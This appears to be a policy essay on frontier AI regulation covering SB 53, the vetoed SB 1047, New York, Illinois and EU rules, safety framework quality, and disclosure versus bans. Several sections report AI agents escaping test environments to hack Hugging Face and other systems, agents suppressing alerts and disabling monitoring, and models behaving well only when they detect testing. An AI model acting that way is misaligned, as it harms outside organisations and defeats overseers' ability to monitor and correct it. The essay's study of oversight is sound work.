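California passed its disclosure law for advanced AI a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. All three laws make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and fine them for breaking their own published rules, but none sets a level of danger above which a model is illegal. The European Union does ban some uses of AI, mostly ones that harm individuals. The leading developers all publish safety frameworks, but outside reviewers give them low marks, and most changes to existing promises have weakened them.

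### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

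| What a large developer must disclose | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Its frontier AI framework | The public | Review at least once a year |
| Any material change to the framework, with a justification | The public | Within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
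| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and how the developer protects the model from theft. The law leaves the content to the developer. For example, it requires the developer to describe its approach to outside testing but sets no minimum amount.

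SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from California's public records law, so the public can't request them. Until January 2027, essentially only the emergency office will read these reports. From then on, it must publish a yearly summary of incidents that leaves out the companies' names.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty covers missing reports, a large developer's failure to follow its own framework, and materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made those statements reasonably and in good faith.

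SB 53 therefore enforces prohibitions that each developer writes for itself. If a company promises not to release a model that passes a certain danger threshold, California can fine it for releasing one. The state can't fine a company on that basis if it made no such promise. A company can also remove a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. A developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. These employees could tell the state when a developer files a false report that outsiders could not detect.

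### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have restricted conduct directly by prohibiting developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to shut those models down.

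SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the compulsory testing, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. It also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic uses. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it adds a revenue test that excludes smaller companies from most duties. He was apparently more willing to accept size thresholds in a milder law, though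 SB 53 does require a state department to recommend updates to them every year.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence behind them. The report says SB 53 should not be California's last law on the subject.

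### New York, Illinois and the EU's Code of Practice

New York's legislature also passed a stricter version of its law, the RAISE Act, before settling for one closer to California's. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments and signed the final version in March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final law uses California's thresholds and much of its wording. The law also creates an oversight office that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

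Illinois went further by requiring audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework rules, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report, and may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the copy. State officials have no explicit right to see the full report. The law includes rules on the auditor's independence, but the developer still hires the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. The audit also tests whether the company complies with its framework, not whether its models are safe.

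Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework duty also starts in 2028, whereas DLA Piper mentions a later start only for the audits.

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a recognised way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, and one risk report for each of their most capable models. Signatories send these documents mainly to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires developers to publish their frameworks.

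| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
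| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

### Summaries of training data

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include, among other things, where the data came from and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no revenue threshold, so it applies to many more companies than SB 53.

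The statute requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own. A company can satisfy much of it with general phrases such as "publicly available web pages", from which an author could not learn whether a particular book was included. Even so, xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The law also has no provision for checking the summaries against the data, a weakness that led Shen and colleagues to draw their parallel with nutrition labels.

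### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains outright bans. Eight have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile
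- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

The EU has since added two more prohibitions through an amending regulation published in July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Earlier that year, the Commission had opened an investigation of the social network X under a different law, after X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised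 images of real people.

A disclosure rule began to apply the same day to companies whose generative AI systems were on the EU market before August. They must now mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Breaking the new bans can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), while failing to mark the output can cost up to €15 million or 3%.

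Researchers have little enforcement of Article 5 to study so far. National authorities are responsible for most enforcement, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. No authority appears to have announced a fine under the article. Some of the banned conduct was already illegal, so the effect of the bans themselves will be hard to isolate. In 2024, for instance, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under data protection law for building a database of scraped faces.

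All ten bans concern uses of AI with recognisable victims. None forbids developers to train or release a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon. European law requires companies to assess and reduce that kind of risk, but leaves them much of the judgement about how much is acceptable.

### New York City's hiring algorithm law

The longest record of compliance with an AI disclosure law comes from hiring in New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the software favours applicants of different sexes and races. An employer may keep using software that does poorly in the audit, though laws against discrimination still apply.

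For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the hiring software.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. It applies only when software replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit may use no such software, may believe that its managers make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Unravelling fails here because applicants can't tell whether an employer's silence has an innocent explanation. Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because a bad audit could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

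The city could have investigated but relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the first two years. In a December 2025 audit, the New York state comptroller found that the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

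Hundreds of small and large employers are much harder to monitor than the handful of well-known companies that make the leading AI models, so a regulator will notice a missing safety framework more easily than a missing hiring audit. The regulator will still have trouble judging whether the framework is adequate or whether the company follows it.

### What the safety frameworks contain

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after companies made voluntary safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

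A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 52%. The low marks therefore reflect both the difficulty of a new field and companies' failure to adopt better rules that their competitors had already published. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or said at what level of capability it would pause development.

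These scores rate companies' documents, so they may understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. The criteria also reflect one view of good risk management, and aviation has far more accident data than AI does on which to base a numerical limit. The scores are still relevant to SB 53, because California can enforce only the commitments a company makes in its framework.

Broader disclosure has also got worse by one measure. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall came from new criteria and newly included companies, so the two averages are not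 strictly comparable. Like Stelling and colleagues' scores, the index mostly predates the California laws, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test of them.

### How companies change their promises

SB 53 lets companies rewrite their frameworks, so it matters whether readers can tell what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version Zhu could find of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by these companies.

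Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or the consequences of a bad result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

Suppose a company promised to test its models every three months and now promises to test them every six. If the company writes in its changelog that it will test less often, the change is announced. If it writes only that it has "updated its testing schedule", the change is partially announced. If it doesn't mention testing there, the change is silent. The strict measure counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient one does not.

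Eight of the twelve revisions came with some explanation from the company. They contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. The silent revision rates are therefore

strict: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

lenient: 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. Zhu leaves them out of both rates. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. But the rates also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu checked one redline and found that it showed all five of that revision's material changes. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure.

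Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the 2x example and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without a number, an outsider would find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

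Zhu also found that 75% of traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This excludes 173 new commitments, which had no earlier version to trace. If all of those counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. Companies have been adding promises while loosening many of their old ones, and a new promise may matter more or less than a loosened one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, though Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings.

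A version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the first round of classification, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 results, then had Claude models repeat the classification several times and reviewed the disagreements. No other person classified the changes independently. In a sample of 50, two other Claude models almost always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material. They agreed with Zhu less often about how well the company had announced it, mostly because they distinguished announced from partially announced changes differently. The lenient rate doesn't depend on that distinction, so it is the more reliable of the two rates.

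The rate also depends on what counts as one change. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Weaker wording doesn't prove that a company has become less careful, but it has legal consequences even if daily practice stays the same, because under SB 53 a company can't be fined for breaking a promise it has withdrawn.

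SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference. A company can meet the requirement by explaining in general terms why it revised its framework, without listing what it changed. The EU's Code asks for a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, but companies can answer that in general terms too. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

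### The Hugging Face hack

The first prominent test of SB 53's incident reporting came in July 2026. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the hack publicly on 21 July.

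State officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one that could lead to dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

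New York's faster deadline would probably have made no difference, because its law defines incidents in almost the same way. SB 1047 might have covered the hack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

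In August, OpenAI said California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### California's lawsuit and the EU's response

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that the company created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community, and it doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. Local governments in California used it to make former manufacturers of lead paint pay to clean up homes.

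Bonta said OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable," according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty and restrict its conduct in ways that SB 53 does not.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An attorney general is one of the most powerful readers a disclosure can have, but companies that see their research quoted in a lawsuit may publish less of it when the law doesn't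 require publication.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As Boone reports, a spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. The court has not yet decided whether any of the state's claims are true.

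California law did not require a report of the Hugging Face hack, but European law may have. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the hack was reportable under the AI Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. The Code of Practice explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

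On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the Commission may have to decide whether the Act applies to them.

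## Whether disclosure can be expected to work for frontier AI

Disclosure has changed firms' conduct most reliably where someone could measure that conduct, check the reported figures and penalize the firm for bad ones. The most capable AI models only partly meet these conditions. Developers can test for many dangerous abilities but can't show that a model has no hidden aims. Outsiders see little of the evidence, and the worst harms would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A ban would not depend on anyone reading a report, but officials would still have to define the danger and detect breaches.

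### What safety tests can show

Methods for testing AI models were still "nascent and ad hoc" in mid-2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California's governor requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model may appear safer in tests than it is in use.

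This is a bigger problem for some claims than for others, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test clearly has that ability. But good answers in a test can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one leaves the same record as a model that has none.

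Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a hidden objective and the other 90 always pass a safety test (the figures are invented). If nine of the ten recognise the test and behave well, 99 models pass and nine of them have a hidden objective, so passing lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.1%. If just one of the ten recognises the test, 91 models pass and one has a hidden objective, so passing lowers the risk to 1.1%. In either case, a developer could truthfully report that its model passed.

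Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internal activity. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, detectors trained on this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. However, current rules do not give independent checkers the access they would need, and Seth and Sankarapu think such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question on their own.

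Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but their results go out of date quickly. In a 2023 class exercise at MIT, students without scientific training got pointers from chatbots on how to cause a pandemic. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, replied that browsing Wikipedia produced much the same pointers. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues cited a comparison in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They advise legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools. A published test score shows marginal risk only if the developer also reports how well people do without the model.

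### Three gaps in the rules on training data

Training data should be easier to disclose than a model's dangers, because the developer already knows what data it used. Shen and colleagues find that the rules on disclosing training data still fall short in three ways.

Their "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is for and what it makes companies publish. An author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs a way to search the training data for it, but no current law requires developers to provide one. Even a search might not settle the matter, because a model can reproduce a passage word for word from fragments, without having trained on the passage itself.

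The "enforcement gap" means that no one is both able and willing to check compliance. California's data law names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaking the disclosure law can cost a developer less than obeying it, because admitting to the use of copyrighted books may lead to a far more expensive copyright suit.

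Even an accurate disclosure may not change conduct, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". If every good model trains on much of the internet, customers who object to this have no good alternative. Companies can also over-report. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by saying that its data may contain every kind of material, which would tell readers nothing useful.

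Safety frameworks have similar gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, partly because a company could say that it considers catastrophic risks unimportant and therefore does essentially nothing about them. Such a statement would attract attention, which might deter a well-known developer, but a vague promise would attract much less.

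### Who can check a developer's claims

SB 53 requires no independent checks, so ARI expects the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments restricted who qualifies for whistleblower protection, making it narrower than its supporters first intended.

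Developers voluntarily give some outsiders access to their internal systems. A researcher at METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. This is good evidence that outside checks find problems developers have missed, but a developer with something to hide can refuse a voluntary check.

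California legislators are considering the Assure Act, which would require third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Guha and colleagues support third-party audits but warned in 2024 that the AI auditing industry was at an early stage. They suggest paying auditors from a common pool and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002.

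The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a common pool. But the engineers who re-checked the plants there could measure soot with an instrument, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting a model's hidden objectives. For now, an AI auditor can more easily establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised than whether the model is safe.

### What each reader could do to a developer

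| Reader | What the reader can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Buy from another developer | They care mostly about how well the model works for them |
| Investors | Sell their shares or refuse new money | They can lose only what they invested |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | They have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price |
| Researchers and journalists | Find and publicise flaws | They need access and can't compel changes |
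| Rivals | Copy better safeguards | They may copy the speed instead |
| Regulators | Investigate, sue or seek new powers | They have few AI specialists |

Business customers are likely to use some disclosures well. Guha and colleagues recommend publishing error rates and test methods because these help a hospital choose a system and help a doctor decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A hospital that buys an inaccurate system bears part of the resulting harm, but it bears almost none of the expected harm from the same model helping a stranger make a weapon.

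Investors read disclosures more carefully, but the disclosures do not always contain much. The essay *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* says that listed companies "disclose only platitudes" about AI. Better reports would still not make investors care about the full harm. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that bankrupts it and costs other people $5 trillion (again, the figures are invented). The expected cost is $5 billion a year to other people but only $500 million to investors. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $1 billion a year, investors would be better off without it, even if they understood every report.

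Disclosure might lead rivals to make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues expect some AI developers to improve their safeguards to match competitors', as plant managers apparently did with emissions, because they want a reputation as the best in the field. But if a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, others may speed up their own research. Faster research might give an AI company a decisive lead over its competitors, whereas lower emissions rarely give a cement company one.

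People outside the market have the least influence, even though they have the most at stake. Bommasani and colleagues note that, unlike a driver who can fasten a seat belt, an individual can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. People outside the market are most likely to gain influence through journalists, campaigners and public officials, who have used several older disclosures most effectively.

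### Rare disasters and near misses

Restaurants get a new grade every few months, so diners can see whether hygiene has improved. An AI catastrophe, however, might happen without smaller ones before it. Kolt (2024) argues that the most serious risks are hard to predict because AI abilities often develop suddenly and unexpectedly.

A clean record therefore tells readers very little. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of ten years without one is

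0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

A developer five times as safe, with a 0.2% chance of a disaster each year, would have a 98% chance of going ten years without one. Both developers would probably report no disasters over that time, and nobody could tell from those reports which was safer.

Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. Guha and colleagues and the California Report both recommend collecting reports of harmful incidents, as American regulators already do for medicines and aircraft. This is cheaper than licensing, and officials do not have to predict every danger. But the reporting threshold has to be low enough to include near misses, and SB 53's threshold excluded the Hugging Face hack. Officials also need to know how much people use each model, because twenty incidents in a billion tasks is a better record than ten in a million.

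Many other AI harms are already common, including scams, biased decisions and false answers. Disclosure is more likely to reduce these, especially false answers, because customers suffer some of the harm and a developer's record builds up within weeks. Legislators should not treat success with these harms as evidence that the same kind of rule will prevent a catastrophe.

### Models used inside the company

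A developer can use a model for its own research long before selling it. Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned or compromised model could plant weaknesses in the company's software or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Their concern also covers models already on sale, because public release does not remove the danger of giving a model access to sensitive systems.

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both cover internal use, but neither specifies exactly what a developer should report about it. Charnock and colleagues propose questions on models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, including:

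- How long do models usually work without a person steering them: seconds, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Have staff tested whether a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?
- Who has access, and which uses does the company forbid?

Companies would publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would protect trade secrets and avoid some of the pressure on rivals to speed up, but fewer people would see the details. A model used only inside the company has no outside customers who could leave, so whether disclosure works depends almost entirely on whether the regulator understands the report and can act on it.

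SB 53 gives the regulator little power to act. As ARI notes, the law does not require a company that discovers a catastrophic risk to reduce it, unless the company's own framework promises to. It also gives the state no emergency powers. Other fields have stricter rules. For example, Bommasani and colleagues point out that biosecurity rules apply to work inside a laboratory whether or not anyone releases the results.

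### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The best argument for SB 53, made in the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, is that the law can produce evidence for later laws even if it does not make today's models much safer. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait.

Bommasani and colleagues support this argument with the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but publicly emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. In both industries, companies had evidence that would have helped legislators.

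The tobacco case also shows that evidence by itself can achieve little. Independent researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964. But the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning because companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Bommasani and colleagues themselves conclude that "transparency alone is insufficient" and call for independent verification.

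Evidence is also more useful when legislators can compare it, as they could with trans fat labels. Because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds, the state may receive several careful reports that it can't compare. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers could register their tests with regulators before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials. That would make it harder to publish only the favorable results.

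Guha and colleagues are more sceptical of disclosure in general, warning that it can be a "politically palatable solution" that gives injured people no remedy, and that incomplete reports can create false confidence. But the supporters and critics are partly the same people. Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho worked on the California Report and on the papers by Guha and Shen. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California Report and contributed to Guha's paper and the Carnegie report before joining Anthropic. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because they all want someone to verify what developers say and differ mainly on how much disclosure can achieve.

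### The case for a ban or a licence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. For "advanced" AI below that level, the bill would work like a licensing rule, requiring developers to get the department's permission and give it complete access to their computer systems and data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

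A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The investor example helps explain why a government might want to intervene before release. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so neither a fine nor a lawsuit afterwards would make it face the whole cost. A licence applies earlier and doesn't depend on customers or shareholders. Guha and colleagues describe a proposal by OpenAI researchers to license the development of the most dangerous models as well as their release, because someone might steal a model or the developer might only use it internally.

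### What a ban would forbid and how officials would detect a breach

A ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a rule against models with hidden objectives would face the same measurement problem as a report about them. Pre-release standards are difficult for general-purpose models because developers don't know everything people will do with them. Officials would also have to decide which updates need a new licence, because delaying an update that fixes a dangerous fault would leave the fault in place.

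Computing power is easier to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Suppose the law forbids training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed. The Sanders bill addresses this by letting the department change the threshold, which keeps the law current but gives officials great power over what companies may do.

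Illegal AI models would be easier to detect than illegal alcohol was. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit the sites and check records of computing use, much as regulators once monitored a few hundred refineries. But they couldn't find an illegal model by sampling the air, as scientists did with CFC-11. A developer could also split its training between sites or move abroad, and a thief could copy a finished model.

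Companies would look for substitutes, as they did when other bans took effect. They might train a model just below the limit and then give it more computing power each time it answers a question, which can greatly improve its performance. Customers might turn to foreign models. Guha and colleagues suggest that inspecting laboratories that make genetic material to order may be a more effective way to prevent biological attacks, because an attacker needs the material whether the instructions came from AI or a library. Such inspections would not help against cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

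### The risk of acting too early

Guha and colleagues compare fears about AI with the alarm over synthetic biology around 2010, when commentators predicted that amateurs would soon engineer deadly viruses. Most amateurs turned out to be learning the basics. A strict law then might have restricted useful research to prevent a danger that did not materialise. But one false alarm is weak evidence of how often such alarms are false, and AI models have already broken into real computer systems.

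Licensing could also do lasting damage to competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a licensing system could take months or years to set up and could leave the market to a handful of rich companies. Guha and colleagues add that outside researchers might find fewer faults if they could no longer study open models. They cite a public project that has found more than 30,000 problems in open-source software. Expensive disclosure rules can also make it harder for small companies to compete, so the concern about competition is partly about the cost of complying, not only about bans.

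How much delay is worthwhile depends on a number nobody knows. If licensing cost $20 billion a year in lost benefits and could prevent a $5 trillion disaster, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of disaster by more than

$20 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.4 percentage points.

At the 1-in-1,000 risk in the investor example, even a perfect licensing system would cost more than it saved. If the risk were 1 in 100, the same system could be worth $50 billion a year. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts expect society-wide harm within months while others think it is decades away, so two well-informed legislators could reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation.

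A mistaken ban is easier to correct if the law provides a way to change it, as the Montreal Protocol did. Weak disclosure rules can also become entrenched, and ARI worries that Congress would find it very hard to update a federal copy of SB 53. The weak federal tobacco rule overrode states that wanted to go further, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If officials rarely used their new power to block models, Americans could end up with less protection than some states now provide.
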